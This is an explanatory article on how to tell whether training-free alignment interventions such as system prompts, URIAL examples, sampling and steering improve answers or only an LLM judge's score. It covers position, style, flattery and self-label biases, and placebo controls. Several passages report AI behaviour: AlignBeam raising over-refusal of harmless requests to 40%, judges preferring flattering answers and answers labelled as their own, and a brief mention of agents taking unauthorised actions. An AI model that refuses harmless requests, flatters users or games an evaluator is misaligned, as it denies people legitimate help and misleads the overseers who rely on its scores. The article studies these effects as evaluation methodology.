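# How to tell whether a cheap alignment intervention improved the model or only the judge's verdict

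## What counts as a cheap alignment intervention, and how is it scored?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. What it writes depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. Alignment is the work of getting the model to behave as its developers and users intend, which includes following instructions, telling the truth and declining to help with serious harm. Developers do most of this through further training, which changes the weights and takes money, data and time.

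A training-free intervention leaves the model's weights unchanged and alters only how someone prompts, samples or steers it. Many take an afternoon to try. People usually test whether one worked with an LLM judge, a second model that scores an answer or chooses the better of two, because it costs less than human raters. In 2023 the documentation of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses LLM judges, listed the price of a thousand verdicts as about $14 from GPT-4 and $300 from crowd-workers. The judged gain is the rise in the judge's score when someone switches the intervention on. It is direct evidence of a change in the judge's verdicts, but it is evidence about the answers only if other explanations fail.

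### The main interventions

A system prompt is a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message, such as "Answer briefly, and say when you are unsure." A prompt written to make a model safer may not do so. When Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) gave a safety prompt to Llama-3.1-8B, an open Meta model with no alignment training, it refused 14.3% of harmful requests, compared with 16.9% without a prompt.

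A developer can also put worked examples in the prompt. To get polite, structured answers, the developer shows the model three questions answered that way before the real question. The examples can stay the same for every user. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach with URIAL, an in-context method that uses three restyled examples and a system prompt. Alternatively, a search tool can pick examples for each question. Lin and colleagues tested such a retrieval variant for comparison. It searched 800,000 question-and-answer pairs for those closest to each new question, which slowed the model down.

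A model's answers to the same question vary, so best-of-N sampling generates several, say sixteen, and keeps the one that a scoring model rates highest. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) treats this as a form of alignment in its own right. In self-revision, the model writes a single draft and is then prompted to find any unsupported claim and rewrite the answer without it.

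Steering changes a model's activations, the list of numbers each layer produces as it processes text. A steering vector is a list of the same length that someone adds to them. If *h* is the activation, *d* the direction and α the strength, the model continues from *h* + α*d* instead of *h*. To make a model more polite, for example, one can take its average activation on polite texts, subtract the average on rude ones, and add the difference while it answers. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) replaces this fixed shift with small add-on matrices whose effect varies with the context. The original weights stay frozen, but the add-ons need preference data and a training run, so MetaSteer falls just outside the definition.

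The last common method mixes in another model's next-word probabilities. AlignBeam (Chawla and colleagues) blends a specialist model, in medicine or finance, say, with a small model that has had safety training. Each token gets the probability α*p* + (1 − α)*q*, where *p* comes from the safe model and *q* from the specialist, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. If the safe model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.8 and the specialist gives it 0.1, the blend gives it 0.45 before rescaling, with α at its default of 0.5. The mixing lasts only for the first few tokens, six in most experiments. The specialist then finishes three candidate answers alone, and an LLM judge picks the safest. All this multiplies the computing time by about five, or by two with a single candidate and no judge, so a "cheap" intervention avoids a training run but may still make the model slower to run.

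### One comparison, followed through

Suppose a developer uses 100 questions to test a system prompt meant to make answers clearer. The model answers each question twice, once without the prompt and once with it. The judge then receives each question with its two answers, labelled A and B, and isn't told which answer used the prompt. The judge's instructions vary. In Arena-Hard, another widely used benchmark, the judge is instructed to write its own answer first, then consider helpfulness, relevance, concision, creativity, errors and missing information, and only then give a verdict (Yorke, 2026, *Behind Aggregate Scores*).

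Next the developer swaps A and B and asks the judge again, because a judge can pick an answer for its position alone. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested three judges of the day on pairs of near-identical answers, made by having one model answer each question twice. GPT-4 returned the same verdict in both orders for 65% of pairs, and Claude-v1 did so for 24%. The test was harsh, since even people could not always tell the answers apart. People can also favour a position. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records a correction in May for voters who favoured the left-hand answer in one stream of its votes.

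The two verdicts on each question then have to be combined into one. Zheng and colleagues count a win only when the same answer wins in both orders, and call everything else a tie. Yorke places the judge's five possible verdicts on a scale from −2 to 2 and averages the two orders, so an answer wins if the judge slightly prefers it in one order and calls a tie in the other. AlpacaEval calls the judge once per question, with the answers in random order, and relies on position effects cancelling out over many questions.

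Say the answers written with the prompt win 48 times, lose 30 times and tie 22 times. The win rate counts each tie as half a win:

(48 + 22 ÷ 2) ÷ 100 = 59%

A system compared with itself scores 50%, so the judged gain is nine percentage points. That gain depends on the counting rule more than one might expect. Arena-Hard's rule counts a strong preference as three wins and a slight one as a single win. If the judge marked 8 of the 48 wins and 20 of the 30 losses as strong, the new answers would get 75 of 156 points. Their win rate would drop to 48%, so the prompt would appear to hurt rather than help, even though the verdicts are the same.

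Published benchmarks rarely compare a model's answers with and without the intervention directly. They compare each version with a fixed baseline model, so the developer runs the whole benchmark twice and subtracts one score from the other. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) defines the win rate as 100 times the judge's average probability of preferring the tested answer to the baseline's. A rise from 24% to 29% against a strong baseline is a judged gain of five points, but it does not mean that the new answers would win 55% of the time against the old ones.

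The alternative to comparing is single-answer scoring, in which the judge marks one answer at a time, usually from 1 to 10. The judged gain is the average mark with the intervention on minus the average with it off. This scales better when there are many systems, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Zheng and colleagues warn that single-answer scoring can miss small differences between two answers, and that absolute marks are likely to shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes. For questions with a known solution, either format can include a reference answer. In their test on ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times out of 20 without a reference and 3 times with one.

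### The benchmarks

Four benchmarks supply most of the numbers in this field.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Who judges, and how | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 805 single instructions | An LLM, against a fixed baseline's answers | Win rate |
| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn conversations | An LLM, marking each turn from 1 to 10 | Average of 160 marks |
| Arena-Hard | 500 difficult user requests | An LLM, against a fixed baseline's answers, in both orders | Win rate |
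| Arena | Whatever visitors type | Visitors, choosing between two unnamed models | Rating |

AlpacaEval draws its instructions from five older test sets. Its last official leaderboard dates from December 2024, according to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, so the leaderboard lists none of the leading models of 2026. MT-Bench, from 2023, covers eight subjects with ten conversations each. In one conversation, the user asks for a travel post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence begins with A. GPT-4 averaged 8.99 out of 10 in 2023, so better models have little room to score higher.

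Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard to separate models more clearly. They sorted 200,000 prompts that people had typed into Arena into about 4,000 topics and had GPT-4 Turbo grade each prompt for qualities such as specificity and complexity. They then took two prompts from each of 250 high-scoring topics. Among 20 leading models, Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of pairs with confidence, compared with 22.6% for MT-Bench. Version 2.0 has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts.

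Arena opened in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads two answers side by side, and picks a winner, declares a tie or marks both as bad. The site hides the models' names until the visitor has voted, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes. On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models. Dubois and colleagues point out that live voting on this scale is too expensive for checking each new prompt during development. The automatic benchmarks exist largely as substitutes for live voting.

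All four remain in use in 2026. Arena adds models almost weekly, and Yorke ran Arena-Hard v2.0 in October. AlpacaEval and MT-Bench are now used mainly in research papers. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) selected both, along with the first Arena-Hard, because post-training papers rely on them so often. *JudgeArena* (2026), a software toolkit released in August, runs all three.

### Ratings and agreement

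Reports of judged results commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each system a positive strength. The probability that one system beats another is its strength divided by the sum of their strengths, so a system with strength 3 has a 60% chance of beating one with strength 2. Arena fits these strengths to its votes and publishes them on a scale like that of chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Its top two models in November scored 1,527 and 1,520, and that 7-point lead means an expected win rate of 51%. With only two systems, the model just returns the win rate. It becomes useful with many systems or when the analyst adds terms, as in length-controlled scoring.

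Cohen's kappa measures how much two judges agree beyond chance. It is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. If two judges agree on 80 of 100 pairs and would agree on 50 by chance, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

The correction matters because raw percentages depend on what one counts. In the 2023 data of Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 and human experts agreed on 85% of first-turn comparisons when ties were left out and on 66% when they were included, with chance levels of 50% and 33%. Those work out at roughly 0.70 and 0.49. (Kappa proper derives the chance level from how often each judge uses each verdict, so both figures are approximate.)

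### What "improved the model" can mean

A training-free intervention can improve the system, meaning the model together with its prompt, its sampling rule and any steering. Strictly speaking, it doesn't improve the model, because the weights stay the same. Removing the prompt brings back the old behaviour. Dubois and colleagues observe that readers usually take an evaluation to be about the model and forget that the prompt is part of what the judge is scoring.

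A better system is still worth having, and a model may well have knowledge that its default answers don't show. Lin and colleagues compared an untuned Llama 2 with its tuned chat version on 1,000 examples. At 77.7% of token positions, the token the tuned model produced was also the one the untuned model ranked first. Where the two differed strongly, the words mostly concerned style and caution, such as "Thank" and "However". This could mean that the right prompt will draw out knowledge the model already has, but it is equally consistent with such a prompt changing little besides manner.

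A usable definition is that the intervention improved the system if, on the kinds of question its users ask, it gives better answers with the intervention than without, and "better" means something other than "preferred by this judge". That leaves four separate claims:

1. The judge prefers the new answers.
2. People prefer them.
3. They are more accurate.
4. They are safer.

None of these establishes another. When Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 3,000 good conversations, its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Although this was a training run, a prompt that altered only style could also raise the MT-Bench score much more than the MMLU score. Using human judges instead of a model does not solve the problem, because crowd-workers also often favour style over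 factual accuracy, according to the AlpacaEval documentation.

The usual benchmarks barely measure safety. According to its documentation, AlpacaEval does not measure the risks a model might pose. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their study largely neglects safety and combines accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single score. In October 2026, Arena launched a separate Alignment Index, which tracks failures such as unauthorised actions in real sessions with AI agents.

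Safety also needs at least two measurements, because a system that refuses everything would score perfectly on harmful requests but be useless. AlignBeam raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, from 17.5% to 94.4%. It also raised over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, from 5.6% to 40.0% on XSTest.

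## How can a judge's score rise when the answers are no better?

An intervention can change an answer in ways that please a judge without making the answer better. It helps to split the judged gain into parts:

judged gain = Δ*Q* + *w*₁Δ*x*₁ + *w*₂Δ*x*₂ + … + ε

Δ*Q* is the change in quality, in points of the judge's score. Each Δ*x* is the change in one surface feature, such as the number of bulleted lists. Its weight *w* is the number of points the judge adds per unit, beyond what the feature is worth to readers. The last term, ε, is noise. Suppose a prompt adds three needless lists to every answer but leaves the content alone. If the judge overvalues each list by 0.1 points on a ten-point scale, the lists add 0.3. If noise happens to add another 0.1, the judged gain is 0.4 although Δ*Q* is zero.

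A judge's general leniency raises scores equally with the intervention on and off, so it cancels out and does not appear in the equation. This holds only if the same judge, with the same instructions, scores both sets of answers. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), ten models marked 600 question-and-answer pairs as accurate or not. Changing the judge shifted leniency by up to 56 percentage points, and more detailed instructions lowered it by 29.

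Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, fit a formal version of the equation to human ratings. In their model, a judge's underlying score is β times the score people would give, plus each feature times its weight. β may be small, meaning that the judge responds only weakly to real quality. On 5,000 Arena questions, all six judges tested gave more credit for bold text than Arena's voters did, and less for length and creativity. A weight can therefore be negative, and a real improvement that adds a negatively weighted feature may look like no gain. These associations come from observed data, so they do not prove that bold text itself caused the higher scores.

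### Routes to a false gain

Most directly, the intervention can add something the judge overvalues. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this with flattery in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They took questions in which the user voices an opinion, for example on whether modern art is lazy, and had a model rewrite an answer to each so that it agreed with the user more effusively. The model then rewrote the flattering version back into a plain one, so that both versions had been rewritten. People preferred the flattering version about half the time, while three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75–85% of the time. A system prompt that asks for warmth could raise judges' scores in the same way, even if users are, on average, indifferent to the change.

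An intervention can also make the answers read more like the judge's own writing, for example when the judge model wrote the worked examples in the prompt. Self-preference may then raise the score.

Selection can raise the score more subtly. A developer who tries twenty prompts and keeps the one this judge scores highest will tend to pick one whose answers scored well by chance or have features the judge overvalues, even if all twenty prompts are equally good.

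Noise alone can raise a judge's score. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimates the smallest improvement that benchmarks can reliably detect when a judge scores answers one at a time. This ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5, while the median improvement in the published results the paper collected was 0.28.

### How judges weighed style against accuracy

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) provide the best-known evidence on the weights in *Style Outweighs Substance*. They used Arena-Hard with a rewritten prompt that required the judge to compare the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. The prompt defined each criterion and instructed the judge not to favour longer answers or let one criterion influence another. It did not specify how much each criterion should count.

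Four judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) scored a set of models. For each judge, Feuer and colleagues correlated the models' scores on each criterion with their overall scores. Averaged across the judges, the correlations were 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness. One fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model ranked above a version of GPT-4. They attribute this to the smaller model's verbose, didactic and blandly polite answers.

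The correlations, even the 0.999, can't show that style caused the verdicts. The same judge gave the style rating and the overall verdict in a single reply, so a good general impression could have raised both. Feuer and colleagues also analysed 12,000 of GPT-4o's judgments and found that its ratings for style, completeness and correctness largely moved together.

Their second experiment is closer to a causal test. They altered all of their top-scoring model's answers in one way at a time and had GPT-4o mini judge them again.

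| Change to every answer | Who made it | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive wording, few synonyms | GPT-4o mini | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | The researchers | 13% |
| Text compressed as far as possible | GPT-4o mini | 63% |
| Sarcastic, rude tone | GPT-4o mini | 96% |

The percentages are relative to the original score, so a 40% win rate would fall to about 35% with a wrong fact in every answer, and to below 2% with a sarcastic tone. One of the wrong answers advised formatting extracted data inconsistently, where the original had advised formatting it consistently.

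However, the alterations differ in severity. One error leaves most of a long answer intact, while the sarcasm instruction called for as much rudeness and jeering as possible throughout. Compression also removed tips and code comments that some users would miss, so part of the 63% may reflect a real loss of quality. Even so, a change of manner could affect this judge's verdict much more than a factual error, so an intervention that only polishes tone might raise the score more than one that corrects mistakes.

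A surface change can also lower the score. When Feuer and colleagues added references to a model's answers to make them look more authoritative, the score fell by about half, and the judge often called the citations unnecessary.

To limit costs, Feuer and colleagues used a single benchmark, in English, and tried only a few of the many possible alterations. They advise against assuming that other judge benchmarks share these biases. Newer models have since replaced all four judges.

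### What has changed by 2026

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) compared two judges from 2024 with five from 2026. They reused most of the twelve bias tests from *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Most of the tests change something that should not affect the verdict, such as the order of the answers. For these, Lukassen and colleagues counted how many verdicts flipped, then subtracted the number that flipped when they sent the same prompt again.

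Swapping the order of the answers flipped 37% and 21% of verdicts for the two older judges, and at most 6% for any of the newer ones. No 2026 LLM judge showed a clear bias towards an answer labelled with a famous model's name, or towards one that most people supposedly preferred. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, but the 2026 judges penalise them.

Judges react to emotional tone and to citations as strongly as they did in 2024. This suggests that the sensitivity to tone in Feuer and colleagues' experiment persists in newer judges. But an emotional rewrite may make an answer less clear, and the added citations were invented, so a judge that marks down either kind of answer may be right.

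The cheapest judges are more easily biased. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text and cost about 37 times less than the 2026 LLM judges. Tone and position biased all eight, and the claim that most people preferred one answer biased five.

The largest audit, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), covers 21 judges from nine providers, three benchmarks and about 541,000 judgments made in March and April. Position bias varied widely between judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the two positions almost equally often, while Qwen 3 8B chose one of them about 69% of the time. Qwen also gave nearly identical verdicts when it repeated a comparison, so a consistent judge can still repeat the same error. Position bias need not produce a false gain, because a developer can run each comparison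 in both orders so that the treated answer appears in each position equally often.

Norman and colleagues found almost no verbosity bias. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. But *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested padded answers and found that three judges favoured the longer version, while Claude favoured the shorter one. The two findings are compatible because naturally longer answers contain extra content as well as filler, and a judge that rewards content and punishes filler could show no correlation overall. Norman and colleagues also warn that they used only one set of judging instructions.

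Their audit also shows that raw agreement with people can overstate a judge's reliability. On MT-Bench, the judges matched the human verdict 79–85% of the time, but their kappas ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement. Chance can't explain all of it, since 85% agreement among three equally likely verdicts would still give a kappa of about 0.78. The rest probably comes from ties, which Norman and colleagues exclude from the raw percentage but apparently count in kappa. Ties made a similar difference in Zheng and colleagues' 2023 data.

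A judge's agreement with people on matters of taste is also weak evidence that it can spot errors. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but came twentieth of 21 on JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a simple predictor could reproduce 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes from surface features alone. A judge could therefore agree with people fairly often just by sharing their taste in presentation.

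Chen and colleagues also tested whether judges detect changes in substance. Seven judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits changed only the wording, while others changed the claim, for example by dropping a "may" or extending a result from one river basin to all basins. At a setting where the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the wording-only edits, they changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim. In terms of the equation, these judges had small weights on surface features and a low β for this kind of quality.

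### Source labels, and why to blind the judge

A judge may also respond to what it is told about an answer. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, isolated this effect by removing writing style. Ten models each picked sets of 20 story elements from a fixed pool of 200 one-sentence descriptions. The same models then scored the sets on a seven-point scale, first with no label. For each judge, Chae and colleagues formed 40 pairs, each containing one of the judge's own sets and another model's set that the judge had scored almost the same. The judge then scored each set again under both of two labels, "your own selection" and "another language model", so one label was false for every set.

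The same set scored 0.43 points higher on average when it was labelled as the judge's own. The set's true source had no detectable effect. All ten judges gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own. Compared with the scores they gave without labels, six of them scored those sets higher and the others lower. In a second test with 90 research proposals, the label raised overall scores by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale and novelty by slightly more, but lowered feasibility by 0.1.

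Other studies have found no such effect. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that LLM judgments of arguments stayed stable whether a label credited a person, an AI or both, and that people were more easily swayed. Famous names did not bias the 2026 LLM judges in Lukassen and colleagues' tests either. The results may differ because Chae and colleagues told the judge that the work was its own, or because they asked for subjective ratings of creative material, but nobody has yet shown which.

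Blinding the judge costs almost nothing, so a developer need not wait for the answer. The rule is to hide from the judge which answer was treated:

- Call the answers A and B in random order, never "original" and "improved".
- Leave the system prompt, worked examples and earlier drafts out of what the judge reads.
- Remove phrases such as "Here is my revised answer", and apply the same clean-up to both sets.

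If a model revises an answer and then judges it in the same conversation, the transcript shows that the answer is the judge's own. Blinding can hide labels but not an answer's style, so the judge's score can still rise without the answer being any better.

### When a judge deserves trust

Judges track human preferences well in many comparisons. Feuer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between Arena-Hard's ranking of eight leading models and the ranking by Arena's voters. The best judges can also identify correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 96% of the time on JudgeBench in Norman and colleagues' audit, with a kappa of 0.88. *Ask Which, Not How Good* found LLM judges more consistent with themselves than human experts were, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that LLM judges are "broadly trustworthy in aggregate".

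This record comes mostly from comparisons in which quality differs a good deal, so Δ*Q* dominates the equation. A test of a cheap intervention compares the same model with and without it, and Δ*Q* may be small. Close comparisons are much harder. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, differences between ten frontier models accounted for only 1.9–4.2% of the variation in scores on three of four sets of questions. A judge that ranks different models reliably can therefore still mislead a developer about whether a prompt improved one of them.

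Surface features can produce a false gain only if the judge overvalues a feature and the intervention changes it. A developer can easily check the second condition by counting words, lists and bold phrases in the answers with and without the intervention, and by reading a sample of each for flattery and tone. If the two sets are similar in these respects, surface features can account for little of the gain, and any false gain is more likely to come from noise or selection.

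## Did the intervention cause the gain, or something changed along with it?

Answers can improve for a reason other than the one the developer has in mind, because an intervention often changes several things at once. A new prompt adds length and layout as well as content, and the developer may also have adjusted how the model samples words. URIAL, the three-example prompt from Lin and colleagues, is a useful case because other researchers later analyzed its components.

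### The original result

URIAL is meant for base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained as assistants. A base model may respond to a question by repeating it or by making up more questions. Lin and colleagues put 1,011 tokens in front of each question. These start with rules, adapted from Llama 2's system prompt, for writing safe, well-structured and detailed answers in an engaging tone, followed by three worked examples. Two of the example answers, on renewable energy and police interrogation, start with a greeting, give a numbered list and end with a summary. The third is a polite refusal to explain how to torture a friend who stole money.

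Lin and colleagues tested URIAL on just-eval-instruct, a set of 1,000 questions they drew from existing sources. GPT-4 rated the answers to 800 ordinary questions on a 1-to-5 scale for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. ChatGPT rated the answers to 200 harmful requests for safety. Averaged over the six ratings, Mistral-7B scored 4.63 with URIAL, while its official tuned version scored 4.44. Llama-2-70B scored 4.74 with URIAL, 4.67 in its tuned version and 3.33 with a bare question template. The smaller Llama-2-7B scored higher in its tuned version (4.47) than with URIAL (4.33). Lin and colleagues concluded that when the base model is strong, tuning may matter less than people had believed.

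The test suited the prompt, whose rules require structure, detail and an engaging tone, because the judges scored answers on clarity, depth and engagement. Lin and colleagues had also modelled the style of the examples on answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4, the two judges. Human annotators who compared 100 pairs of answers preferred Mistral with URIAL in 20% of cases and the tuned version in 9%, and called the other 71% ties.

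### Other questions, other models and a second turn

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) compared URIAL with tuned models on MT-Bench, which had supplied only 8% of the questions in URIAL's original evaluation. The comparison covered nine base models and took some of the scores from URIAL's own code repository. For all nine, the tuned version had a higher average score across both turns than the base model with URIAL. Llama-3-70B, for example, averaged 6.40 with URIAL and 8.74 when tuned.

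| Base model | Turn 1, URIAL | Turn 1, tuned | Turn 2, URIAL | Turn 2, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |

URIAL beat the tuned version on the first turn for only two models, Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Llama-2-70B, the same two for which Lin and colleagues had reported wins. Zhao and colleagues suggest that URIAL's examples may suit the models used to choose them. Better tuning probably matters too. From Llama-2-70B to Llama-3-70B, the first-turn score with URIAL barely changed, while the tuned version's rose by 1.59 points.

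URIAL did much worse on the second turn. On Mistral-7B-v0.2, its examples raised the first-turn score by 0.47 points but lowered the second-turn score from 5.68 to 5.55, so the average gain was only 0.17. On Llama-3.1-8B, the second-turn score rose slightly, from 5.17 to 5.31. URIAL may do worse on the second turn because all three of its examples are single exchanges. Lin and colleagues had supported their claim that URIAL handles longer conversations with a single case, a chat about a Bloody Mary in which the model says "Hello!" again on the second and fourth turns.

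Zhao and colleagues fixed this weakness in Llama-3.1-8B by extending each example to two turns, which raised its second-turn score to 6.44. Mistral's score only returned to 5.68 with this change, but reached 6.31 when they instead added three new two-turn examples under a separate heading.

### Taking the prompt apart

Sampling settings control how a model picks each token based on the probabilities it assigns. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, and higher temperatures let it pick less likely ones. A repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. URIAL's code uses temperature 0 and a penalty of 1.15, while MT-Bench by default varies the temperature by topic and applies no penalty.

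Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn with URIAL's settings and no examples, compared with 7.00 with the full prompt. Anyone who ran URIAL with its own settings and the plain model with the benchmark's defaults would credit the prompt with the effect of the settings as well as its own. Lin and colleagues avoided this mistake by using the same settings for a base model with and without URIAL. With URIAL, the model also scored about the same at almost every setting Zhao and colleagues tried, a benefit that a comparison at one good setting would miss.

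They next tested every subset of the three examples, with and without the rules. The rules made no clear difference. First-turn scores rose as they added examples, but second-turn scores fell. Then they altered the examples themselves. The table gives first-turn scores.

| Examples in the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
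| Answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Each answer paired with the wrong question | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Complete examples | 6.99 | 6.95 |

(The 6.52 and the earlier 6.61 come from the same set-up. The difference is the judge's own variation.)

Answers alone worked almost as well as complete examples, so these three examples seem to help mainly by showing what an answer looks like. Prompt length can't explain the gain, because the mismatched version contains the same text as the full prompt yet scored lower than no examples. But the link between question and answer does matter when the examples are better. When Zhao and colleagues used six examples, including three selected for high scores, the complete version beat the answers alone by 0.41 points on Mistral and 0.83 on Llama.

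### What survived

With the same settings, these two models scored about 0.4 to 0.7 points out of ten higher on the first turn with URIAL than without it. The effect was larger on AlpacaEval, where the win rate, adjusted for answer length, rose from 2.9% to 8.2% on Mistral and from 3.0% to 7.3% on Llama.

Better examples increased the gain. Three random examples from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs, gave AlpacaEval win rates of 12.5% and 11.6%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the SkillMix answers, so a judge from the same family may have favoured them. Zhao and colleagues also tried each of 100 SkillMix examples as a fourth example and kept the one with the highest MT-Bench score. Adding that example raised Llama's first-turn score from 6.95 to 7.61 and its AlpacaEval win rate to 8.6%. For Mistral, the same procedure raised the MT-Bench score but lowered the AlpacaEval win rate from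 8.2% to 7.5%.

The gain does not carry over to models that are already tuned. On the tuned Mistral-7B-v0.2, URIAL lowered the score from 7.92 to 7.58 on the first turn and from 7.18 to 6.48 on the second. A developer who starts from a tuned model, as most now do, can't assume that a prompt tested on base models will help.

### Tests since 2025

Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025), in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, returned to the original test questions with newer models, using temperature 0 throughout. These are their English averages out of 5, leaving out safety:

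| Base model | Bare question | URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.45 | 3.85 | 4.62 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 3.78 | 4.27 | 4.29 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.99 | 2.70 | 4.20 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 1.68 | 2.96 | 3.28 |

URIAL helped every model. With twelve examples instead of three, EuroLLM 9B scored 0.06 points higher than its tuned version. That tuned version may be a weaker comparison, because EuroLLM's tuned versions, unlike Llama's, have had no training on human preferences. Without using a judge's scores, Ponce and Etchegoyhen also counted answers that never ended or included code nobody had asked for. On Llama 3.2 1B, these fell from 23.75% of answers to 13.4% with URIAL, so at least part of the improvement is in the answers themselves.

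Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025) report the most favourable recent result in *RIDE*. They measured how much each candidate example raised a judge's marks, then had GPT-4o rewrite the best ones in the styles that scored well. With these examples, Mistral-7B-v0.1 beat its tuned version on all three benchmarks they used. But Mistral is one of the two models on which URIAL had already done well, and all the base models in the study are old. GPT-4o also served as the judge. On AlpacaEval, Mistral's answers were 41% longer with the highest-scoring set of examples than with URIAL.

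*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) supports the broader idea that a base model needs little extra information to perform well. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised OLMo3-32B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to 72.2%. Without such help, the base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. These scores count correct answers rather than relying on a judge's opinion, but the study concerns short adaptations in general and not URIAL.

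### The controls, and what each rules out

| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| The same sampling settings and number of attempts | The settings or the extra attempts produced the gain |
| A placebo prompt of equal length and similar layout | Any prompt of that size and shape would have helped |
| Removing one component at a time | One part does the work and the rest adds nothing |
| A strong plain prompt as the baseline | A clear, simple instruction would have done as well |
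| Questions and models the authors did not choose | The prompt suits only the cases it was built on |
| At least two turns of conversation | The first answer improves at the expense of later ones |

A placebo prompt keeps the form of the real one but removes the content that is supposed to help. In *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), the content of a list of French–English word pairs contributed nothing to a small French-trained model's scores on three English tests. With the same answer template, adding the list raised scores by 2.33 percentage points, and adding random, unrelated entries raised them by 2.60. The list had seemed to add 5 to 9 points when the prompts with and without it used different answer templates.

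İşcan (2026), in *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?*, tested a prompt that tells a coding model to try to refute its own program, as the philosopher Karl Popper said scientists should do with their theories. A very small model had eight attempts at each of 164 problems, and unit tests checked the results. It solved 34.8% of the problems with no added prompt, 56.7% with the full prompt, and 56.7% with only the prompt's headings. With a placebo prompt of equal length that gave general coding advice, it solved 54.3%. So the prompt helped this model, but its Popperian procedure had no detectable effect. An LLM judge could easily have missed this, since İşcan's judge gave 10 out of 20 points for substance to an output that contained only the Popperian headings.

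A developer can build a placebo by writing general advice on the same task that matches the real prompt's length, layout and required output format. One wording may be unusually good or bad, so it is better to write several. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) uses five paraphrases of its length-matched prompt for comparison.

The search for a placebo prompt should also be as extensive as the search for the real one. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for system prompts that had nothing to do with the task but raised accuracy. On Qwen3.5-27B, the prompts they found averaged 73.2% over seven benchmarks, compared with 68.0% for PromptWizard, a tool that optimises prompts for the task itself, and 60.1% for the best standard prompt. On three smaller models, the best ordinary method did better, but by only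 about a point or less. A heavily searched prompt may therefore beat a single unsearched placebo even if the content of the searched prompt does nothing.

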